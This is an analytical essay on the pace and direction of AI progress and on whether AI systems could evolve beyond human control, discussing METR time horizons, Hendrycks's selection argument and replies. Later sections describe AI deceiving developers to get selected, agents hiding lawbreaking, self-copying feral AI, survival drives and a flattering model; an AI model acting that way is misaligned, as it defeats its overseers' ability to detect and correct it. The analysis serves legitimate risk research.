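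Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in one input, training compute, was not the cause.

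Epoch's index shows no comparable acceleration in the best public models up to September 2026. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. Including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but only weak evidence so far that the whole field has doubled its pace.

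### Progress on real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about useful work. A computer can score them, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

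Companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend. But the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and only 16 in October, because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. These figures are rough, especially at 80%, since they extrapolate to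 tasks much shorter than those in OpenAI's two groups.

Naam, who focuses on the 80% horizon, also puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that AI is improving much more slowly at real research than the famous charts imply. That seems right for reliability, but for tasks that an agent completes only about half the time, OpenAI's figures are closer to the benchmark trend than he suggests.

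### Computing power and money

Much of the progress comes from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Better methods also let developers get the same performance from less computing, and estimates of this gain range from about 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Because the two effects multiply, one can compare them by counting how often each doubles, which is about twice a year for computing power and 1.1 to 1.5 times a year for efficiency. By this count, extra computing power accounts for 58% to 66% of the combined growth.

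AI developers can raise money for rapid yearly increases in resources because investors expect future systems to be much better. Natural selection has no close counterpart to this, since a species' food supply doesn't grow in response to the expected success of its descendants. If spending rises smoothly, capabilities can rise smoothly too, whether or not any selection takes place.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, points out that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps, as one would expect if more computing power improves models gradually. Relying on computing power also makes the trend vulnerable, because companies can't increase their spending at this rate forever.

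Computing power and better methods may not be separate causes of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better method helps only if developers have enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, a major discovery would have little effect at first, and its benefits would arrive gradually as developers bought more computers.

### How much came from a few large changes

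Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes in method had made training more efficient. They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if a new method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computing. Starting from a small modern transformer, they reversed one improvement at a time, such as the gated layers that Shazeer proposed or the procedure for adjusting the weights. Most of these changes gave a gain of less than twofold. The separate gains made since the networks that transformers replaced multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

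That was far below the 22,000-fold gain that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. They then extrapolated to the computing power of a typical notable model of 2023, with these results:

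| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together these come to about 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

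Performance can still rise smoothly. Once developers have the transformer, every increase in computing power widens its lead over the LSTM, so a chart that uses the LSTM as its baseline will show methods improving every year even if nobody invents anything. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers. This is the reverse of punctuated equilibrium, in which gradual changes in form look sudden in the fossil record.

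The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating small experiments to far larger training runs, and a small error in how fast LSTMs improve with scale would change it a good deal. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data and everything since 2023. Other estimates disagree about both the size and the source of the gains:

- Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times higher. It implies that efficiency doubled about every eight months.
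- Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting a statistical bias might make such estimates about ten times smaller.
- Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or a doubling about every 16 months.
- Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han argued in September 2026 that recent progress in the main stage of training comes mostly from better data.

Training models to reason at length may be another large change. Ho and a colleague estimated that it was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in computing power. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions that they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The best models could handle questions that take people about three minutes, and that length had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so this rate isn't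 directly comparable with METR's, but written reasoning probably accounts for much of the recent speed of progress.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on leaps

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AI would advance in a sudden leap. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might leave every competitor far behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across firms. He thought a single project was unlikely to get so far ahead, because firms buy, copy and adapt one another's innovations.

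Yudkowsky based part of his argument on human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, and natural selection worked in the same blind way throughout. Our brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzees' but similar in overall plan. Yet humans build cities and spacecraft, which is far more than a threefold improvement in toolmaking. Yudkowsky inferred that steady improvement in a design can bring a huge leap in what it can do, and that AI research might produce a similar leap.

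Hanson put more weight on culture. A person who grew up alone would invent very little, and people needed many thousands of years of shared innovations to get from stone tools to farming. If so, whole populations made the leap slowly, over many lifetimes. AI models already learn from human culture through their training data, so they can't gain this advantage again.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Science and advanced technology played almost no part in the lives of chimpanzees' ancestors, so evolution had hardly selected for skill at them, and fairly simple changes could have made those ancestors far better at technology. Once selection began to favor this ability, it improved quickly. Humans have a much smaller advantage over chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do. AI developers constantly try to make their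 models useful, so Christiano thought they were unlikely to leave such easy improvements undiscovered. He expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before much stronger ones arrived, and predicted that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

Hanson has been mostly right so far about how advances spread. DeepSeek published a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 within months of its release, and Anthropic caught up with companies that had been ahead of it. The transformer, the largest advance in Gundlach and colleagues' table, gave its inventors at Google no lasting lead because they published it in 2017. Hanson seems less right to have expected many small innovations, if a single change of architecture really outweighs everything else in that table.

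The smooth trends don't refute Yudkowsky, because he expected the leap to come from an AI that improves itself, and people still direct AI research. He also did slightly better than Christiano on a forecast they made in 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano did, which is modest evidence that he had the better picture. But DeepMind's systems had missed gold by a single point the year before, so the result was hardly a leap.

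Christiano's view fits METR's record best, because even the largest departures from the trend amount to months of progress. His economic prediction remains untested, since world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. Continuous progress can still be very fast, and Christiano now thinks the danger may be close. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. He was on OpenAI's board by then but was speaking for himself. The article notes that most people who worry about such disasters expect them to be years away.

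A weak point in Christiano's reply about chimpanzees is that developers can directly improve only the abilities they can measure. They have trained models intensively on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but much less effectively on judgement, which METR found lacking. Training may have barely improved models' judgement, just as natural selection had barely improved the technological ability of chimpanzees' ancestors. Developers may also overlook a method that looks mediocre in small experiments but works well at a large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. An efficient way to train judgement, or a larger test of a neglected method, could therefore produce the kind of jump that Christiano thought unlikely.

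## Direction: how far the course of technology is fixed

If developers overlook a good method, somebody else may find it within a year, or nobody may find it for decades. Forecasts of where AI is heading, as opposed to how fast, depend on which is more common. Biologists have argued over the same question about living things, with good evidence on both sides.

### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would reappear, because too much had depended on events that could easily have gone differently. Biologists call this dependence contingency. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould used the word loosely, sometimes to mean that identical starting points could lead to different outcomes by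 chance, and sometimes to mean that a slight difference at the start could change everything afterwards.

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, a study of fish in extreme habitats, he compared evolution to a drop of water that follows the easiest path and is sure to reach the ocean. He based his argument on convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to the same problem. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately. Octopuses and humans both see with a lens, an iris and a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eye.

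But lineages with the same problem often solve it differently. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, eats them too, but it gnaws into the wood and hooks the grubs out with a long, thin finger.

Both sides can keep collecting examples, so the American biologist Richard Lenski ran an experiment. In 1988 he started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor and kept them apart in identical flasks of sugar solution. His team froze samples every 500 generations. All 12 populations evolved to grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor. Many of the useful mutations were in the same genes across populations, though rarely at the same letter of the DNA.

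The solution also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew several times larger. None of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after 70,000 generations, as Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) report in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

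Citrate use may have evolved in only one of the 12 populations because it took a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of them at any time, or because it required earlier mutations that only that population happened to have. To find out which, the team restarted the population from samples frozen at 16 points in its history. If one rare mutation was enough, citrate use should have re-evolved about equally often from every point. But it re-evolved only from samples from generation 20,000 or later, so something that had happened by then made it possible or much more likely.

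Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, later found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even in the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, bacteria that used sugar better were spreading so fast that a weak citrate user could not have kept up. Other researchers have since obtained more citrate users by selecting for the trait intensely and for a long time. The trait was therefore very unlikely to arise as a by-product of selection for growth on sugar, but much more likely when researchers selected for it directly.

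Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such experiments, mostly on microbes. Populations usually reached similar fitness but differed more in their traits and most of all in their genes. Lineages were less likely to converge the longer they had been apart and the more their surroundings had differed.

### Simultaneous inventions

Convergence also occurs in technology. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, for example, and at least six claimed to have put electric motors on railways. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever the inventor is, but they did not think anyone could know in advance that it would be made.

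A list of simultaneous discoveries doesn't show how common they are, so the economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also count the discoveries made only once. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that someone else made the discovery first in about 2.5% of projects. For projects to work out the shapes of proteins, the figure was 2.9%. Disputes over who had invented something first affected only about one US patent in 5,000.

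If a scientist drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is *p* per year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years is

(1 − *p*)^20.

If *p* is 2–3%, an ordinary idea has a 54–67% chance of staying lost for two decades. If *p* is 10%, the chance is only 12%. Clancy thinks a *p* of 10% may suit ideas that people expect to be important, because more teams pursue them. Groups of scientists do concentrate on the proteins that look most promising. The ideas most likely to stay lost are those whose importance nobody can see until afterwards, much like citrate use in a population evolving to live on sugar.

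### The Mechanize argument

The strongest recent statement of the case for a fixed course comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue as follows:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, so inventions can arrive only in certain orders.
2. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once.
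3. Isolated societies develop the same basic technologies, as the Aztecs and the Spanish did, so each problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Societies can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage.
5. AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that merely assists them.
6. Full automation is therefore inevitable, and people can only bring it sooner or later.

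Inventions depend on earlier ones, but this alone does little to fix the course of technology. If ten inventions all require electricity but not one another, they can still arrive in more than 3.6 million different orders.

Inventions often don't arrive as soon as they become possible. Brian Potter, a writer on the history of technology, notes in a passage reproduced by the blog (Roughly) Daily that everything needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put it together. Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4 as an example of quick arrival. They estimate that enough computing power existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. This example shows how fast a company moves when it already knows what it wants to build.

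The Aztecs are better evidence, because they and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, much like the populations in Lenski's flasks. Both peoples had irrigation, taxes, currency and standing armies. But they had converged more on what they needed to do than on the tools for doing it. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, because they had no animals to pull them, and they cut mostly with volcanic glass instead of iron.

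The claim about control is hard to test as it stands. Barnett and colleagues count failed restrictions, such as US limits on encryption in the 1990s, as evidence for their view. They explain restrictions that have held by saying that the technology had substitutes, as nuclear power did, or that too little time has passed, as with human cloning. These explanations may be correct, but because the theory can account for both outcomes, neither gives it much support.

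Barnett and colleagues support their case for replacement over assistance with an example. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room he is in, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. This is an advantage if the robots are cheap and reliable enough, but the example leaves out who owns them and what happens to the cleaners. Barnett and colleagues add the separate claim that full automation is desirable. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is also a technological determinist and is worried for that reason. He argues that if governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour, those citizens will have to hope that their rulers are kind.

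### Keyboards and lock-in

The standard example of contingency in technology is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why it had survived competition from a supposedly faster layout that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. He argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. Once enough people had chosen it, each newcomer had good reason to do the same, an effect economists call lock-in.

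W. Brian Arthur, whose work influenced David, studied a model of it. Suppose that half of buyers value keyboard A 10 points more than B, half value B 10 points more than A, and each existing user of a keyboard makes it worth 1 point more to the next buyer. Once one keyboard leads by 11 users, even buyers who prefer the other will choose it, so the other never sells again. If buyers arrive in random order, this happens after 121 purchases on average, and either keyboard may win.

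In the same model, chance can lock in a slightly worse design, but it seldom does so when a larger majority of buyers prefer the alternative from the start. If 55% of buyers prefer B, A still takes the whole market about one time in ten. If 60% prefer B, A wins only about one time in 88.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY may be no worse than Dvorak's layout. David had relied on US Navy tests from the 1940s in which typists retrained on Dvorak's layout did very well. Liebowitz and Margolis found these tests badly controlled and suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in them. A government study in 1956 found no benefit from retraining. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* notes that Dvorak funded much of the testing that favoured his layout.

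Others deny that the QWERTY layout was an accident. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) attributes it to deliberate design and a strategy for competition and patents. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient adaptations to local needs.

The critics have made it doubtful that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but they have not shown that the layout would have been the same if history had gone differently. France and Britain still use different layouts. A forecaster in 1870 might have predicted that offices would want a writing machine, but probably not how its keys would be arranged.

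### The hardware lottery

Lock-in matters more when the losing design might have been much better. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that ideas in AI often succeed because they suit the available computers and software rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks, for which researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. Ordinary processors were poor at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that networks require, and the most popular programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach based on logical rules.

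Graphics processors, which were designed for video games, revived neural networks because they can do many simple calculations at once. Researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, with one that did the same task a year later with two cores and four graphics processors. Without video games, the field might have waited even longer for suitable hardware.

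This history supports both sides. The chance availability of graphics chips seems to have affected when neural networks succeeded, but they did succeed, and nobody can test whether they would have succeeded without those chips. Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

Hooker expected the problem to get worse as companies built chips specially for neural networks. Capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps instead of writing one word after another. Chips tuned to transformers may hold text diffusion back even if it would be better in the long run. Hooker estimated that a new generation of chip takes $30–80 million and two to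 three years to develop. A large AI company could afford that for a clearly superior design, but a university team with a promising hunch could not.

### Convergence or copying in AI

Nearly all the leading AI models are transformers, and their developers train them in much the same stages. Camera eyes are evidence that evolution follows a fixed course because octopuses and vertebrates evolved them independently. The similarities among AI models are the same kind of evidence about technology only if their developers arrived at them independently.

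Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after the British scientist Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. If ten villages all learned a custom from the same neighbour, they count as one case, not ten. The transformer is also a single case, however many companies use it, because they all adopted it after Google researchers published it in 2017.

Training models to reason is closer to independent invention. DeepSeek had to work out for itself most of what OpenAI kept secret about o1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar method within days of DeepSeek's. Both rewarded a model mainly for correct final answers, without some of the more elaborate techniques that outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using. This suggests that the simple method was easy to find. But both companies had already seen that o1 worked, and OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement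 learning, which means training by reward.

Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight, is better evidence because it comes from a time when researchers communicated less. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Several people found the same solution, but decades passed before anyone could make much use of it.

Similar abilities are weaker evidence of a fixed course than they look, because rival companies aim at the same benchmarks and customers. Periods when communication stopped are more informative. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85% and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. Around 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20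 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. If AI companies stop publishing and hiring from one another, their methods should drift apart in the same way. If they don't, that will be much better evidence of a fixed course than anything available now.

### Do models share a picture of the world?

Companies may copy designs, but each model learns its own weights, and what models learn might converge without any copying. A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image models and text models, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

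One way to test this is to give two models the same 1,000 items, for example as pictures to one and as captions to the other. For each item, researchers list the ten other items whose representations are most similar to it in each model, then count how many appear on both lists. For two unrelated models, about 1% of the items on the lists would match by chance. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items and gives 1 for a perfect match.

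Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains their finding that larger models can score higher on similarity without being meaningfully more alike. They shuffled the data to estimate the scores chance would produce, and corrected for them. After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in shared neighbours remained. As models grow, their representations increasingly match in which things are most alike, but not in how far apart things are.

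Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the number of items tested, and it drops sharply when researchers use many more. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes this at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The ten nearest items among a million are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand, so two models have to agree on much finer distinctions.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more awkward result for the hypothesis. Untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had only 0.612. Training had apparently made them less alike, and the paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared language data. The exact figures may mean little, since CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction. The point about ancestry still stands,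 however. Two transformers trained on much of the same internet text are like bacteria from one flask, and Lenski's work suggests they would adapt in similar ways.

A match between image models and text models is better evidence, because pictures and sentences are such different kinds of data. But people chose what to photograph and how to describe it, so the models may be converging on human habits as well as on the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure isn't enough to show a shared model of reality. None of these papers gives much reason to think the next architecture is already settled.

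### Room for choice

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that every important technology will arrive eventually, people could still affect the order, which can matter a great deal. For example, a dangerous technology and a safeguard against it might each be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. The danger then comes first half the time, and the average wait for protection is 3.3 years, counting the wait as zero when the safeguard comes first. If governments delay the danger by five years, it comes first only 28% of the time and the average wait falls to 1.4 years. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago defends this kind of policy, known as differential technology development, against Mechanize.

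In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg called for a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Their colleagues largely complied, met the next year at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, and then resumed their work. The technology still developed, but with precautions it might otherwise have lacked.

Societies have also chosen between technologies that do the same job. France and Italy both had nuclear reactors by the 1960s. After the 1973 oil crisis, France built enough reactors to supply around 70% of its electricity, while Italy closed its last ones in 1990 after a referendum. Italy had substitutes for nuclear power, as Barnett and colleagues would point out, but most technologies have substitutes, so their argument leaves room for a good deal of choice.

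Nuclear weapons, cited as an example of a technology without substitutes, have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, alliances and threats probably kept dozens of governments from building nuclear weapons, though they did not abolish them.

AI may be harder to restrain than any of these, since software is easy to copy and the commercial rewards come quickly. That is a reason to expect some policies to fail. But people can still choose a course that others can predict, as most drivers do when they stop at a red light.

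### Functions and designs

Both the bacteria and the inventions suggest that broad outcomes are easier to forecast than details. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues that evolution can be predictable at higher levels even though individual mutations are not. Lenski could have safely predicted that all 12 populations would grow faster, but not which letters of DNA would change. In technology, the higher level is the function people want, and the lower level is the design that provides it. A forecaster in 1900 could have been confident that travellers would pay to cross the Atlantic faster without foreseeing the jet engine.

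AI companies are likely to keep trying to build systems that do longer tasks with less supervision, because customers already pay for this and many teams are working on it. It is much less certain that those systems will still be transformers in ten years. A better design may exist that nobody has tried at scale, or transformers may remain in use because current chips suit them.

However, demand doesn't guarantee supply. For generations, people have wanted cheap fusion power and robots that do the housework. People also don't always know what they will want. Edison expected his phonograph to be used to preserve the last words of the dying and to teach spelling, and Hooker recounts that Edison was disappointed when people used it to play popular music.

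## Whether AI systems could evolve outside human control

People's preferences can direct AI only while people decide which systems get copied. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that people may gradually lose this power without intending to. He starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and concludes that AI systems could spread at humanity's expense.

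### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will adopt whichever systems work best and supervise them less and less.
3. Selection among AI systems may therefore overpower developers' efforts to make them safe.
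4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the circumstances that produce altruism in animals are unlikely to apply to AI.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

The first premise is easy to accept, but it does little to show that AI systems could escape human control. Hendrycks requires only that new systems resemble older ones, whether because developers copied the weights, reused the training data or imitated a competitor. Knives also meet the conditions, and nobody expects them to escape human control. He adds that AI generations might one day last minutes, which would speed up selection but would not determine its direction.

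The conclusion depends on the other premises. To argue that competition erodes safety, Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but they understand much less about how a large language model reaches an answer. He also imagines a company whose managers stop checking an AI's work after it has written good advertisements for a year, and eventually let it plan whole campaigns. These examples make it plausible that companies will give up understanding and oversight in exchange for performance, but they don't show that the systems companies adopt will be selfish.

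The argument also depends heavily on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks's examples from nature include male lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals, causing the mothers to mate again sooner. Selfishness in this sense requires no intent, in lions or in AI. But he also says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even applies the word to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. That definition would make the transformer selfish too. Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but much less alarming, because the traits people fear are deception, a drive for power and resistance to being switched off.

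His best argument for those traits is that an agent that only tries not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. Suppose these extra options let it earn 5% more, and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. Lawbreaking agents would then grow from 1% of the market to half in about 94 rounds of copying. But if courts or customers forced companies to withdraw more than about 4.8% of the lawbreaking agents in each round, their share would shrink. The outcome therefore depends on how often people discover the harm and act on it. An agent that hides its offences well can spread despite strict penalties, a possibility that Harris has modelled formally.

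Hendrycks doesn't consider the outcome inevitable. He proposes designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do and regulating their developers. He also says enough international coordination could weaken the competition that drives selection.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this supports Hendrycks's prediction. They say he relies on two meanings of natural selection. The minimal meaning covers any population that meets the conditions, including one managed by breeders. The other is blind selection, which made wild animals selfish and in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Hendrycks set the distinction aside because it makes little difference to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs either way, but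 think the distinction determines which traits it favours.

They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction humans control. Many dog breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. Lewontin's conditions held throughout, since dogs varied, puppies inherited their parents' temperaments, and some dogs left more puppies than others. Yet the result was the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI. Domestication can also be incomplete, as with house cats, most of which still choose their own mates.

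AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People decided to build, test and release GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to discard models that show signs of selfishness or deceit, as breeders discard vicious dogs. But domestication does not guarantee safety. Some breeders selected dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently while fully controlling which ones it copied.

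Competition might still force developers to select for traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and bad security can ruin them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards.

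These examples work because everyone can recognise a plane crash, and regulators and courts can punish those responsible. But users of GPT-4o liked a version that flattered them, so competition for their approval made the fault more likely to survive. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but they answer that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding inheritance. Breeders also made mistakes, such as producing poisonous varieties of potato, but their ignorance didn't make selection blind.

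A model might also understand what its developers are looking for and behave well only to get selected. Boudry and Friederich object that the argument is circular, because a model would need selfish goals before it had a reason to deceive anyone. But training could accidentally give a model an unwanted goal, and selection could then preserve that goal because the model hid it. They argue more convincingly that a Darwinian explanation requires deception to build up over many generations while developers fail to select against it. As they acknowledge, a single deceptive model could cause a disaster without any evolution.

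Boudry and Friederich also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. They would expect selection to favour self-preservation and dominance if AI systems went feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Feral AI systems would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that this will happen by accident, or that somebody will arrange it deliberately.

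### Why current systems may lack a survival drive

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what AI developers select. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, points out that an animal must survive before it can pass anything on, so animal minds evolved around survival. Developers instead choose weights that reduce errors, architectures that learn efficiently and data that produces useful behaviour. They don't normally reward a system for continuing to exist.

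He argues that, by default, such a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task and has no goals of its own between tasks. It may not be a single thing that could preserve itself, because one product can combine dozens of models that each run for a few seconds, and many copies can share what each has learned. In his view, knowledge can therefore persist without a self that wants to survive.

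Drexler still sees risks from AI. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live and often wanted power, so they can imitate those motives when the context suggests it. He thinks selection for pleasing people may be the greater danger, since social media algorithms have already harmed users by doing what companies selected them to do. In a footnote, he also warns about economic pressures on AI systems and the companies that run them.

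The argument explains why intelligence does not by itself produce a survival drive, but AI systems may not always lack one. Companies increasingly want agents that can pursue a task for days, remember what they have learned and work around obstacles. A model rewarded for finishing long tasks might treat being switched off as another obstacle, even if nobody selected it for survival.

### Breeders and ecosystems

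The debate became more prominent in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. *Evolvable AI* is about AI systems whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it.

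Tierra, an artificial world from the early 1990s, is a small, safely confined ecosystem of this kind. Short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone choosing the winners. Over many generations, parasites appeared, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

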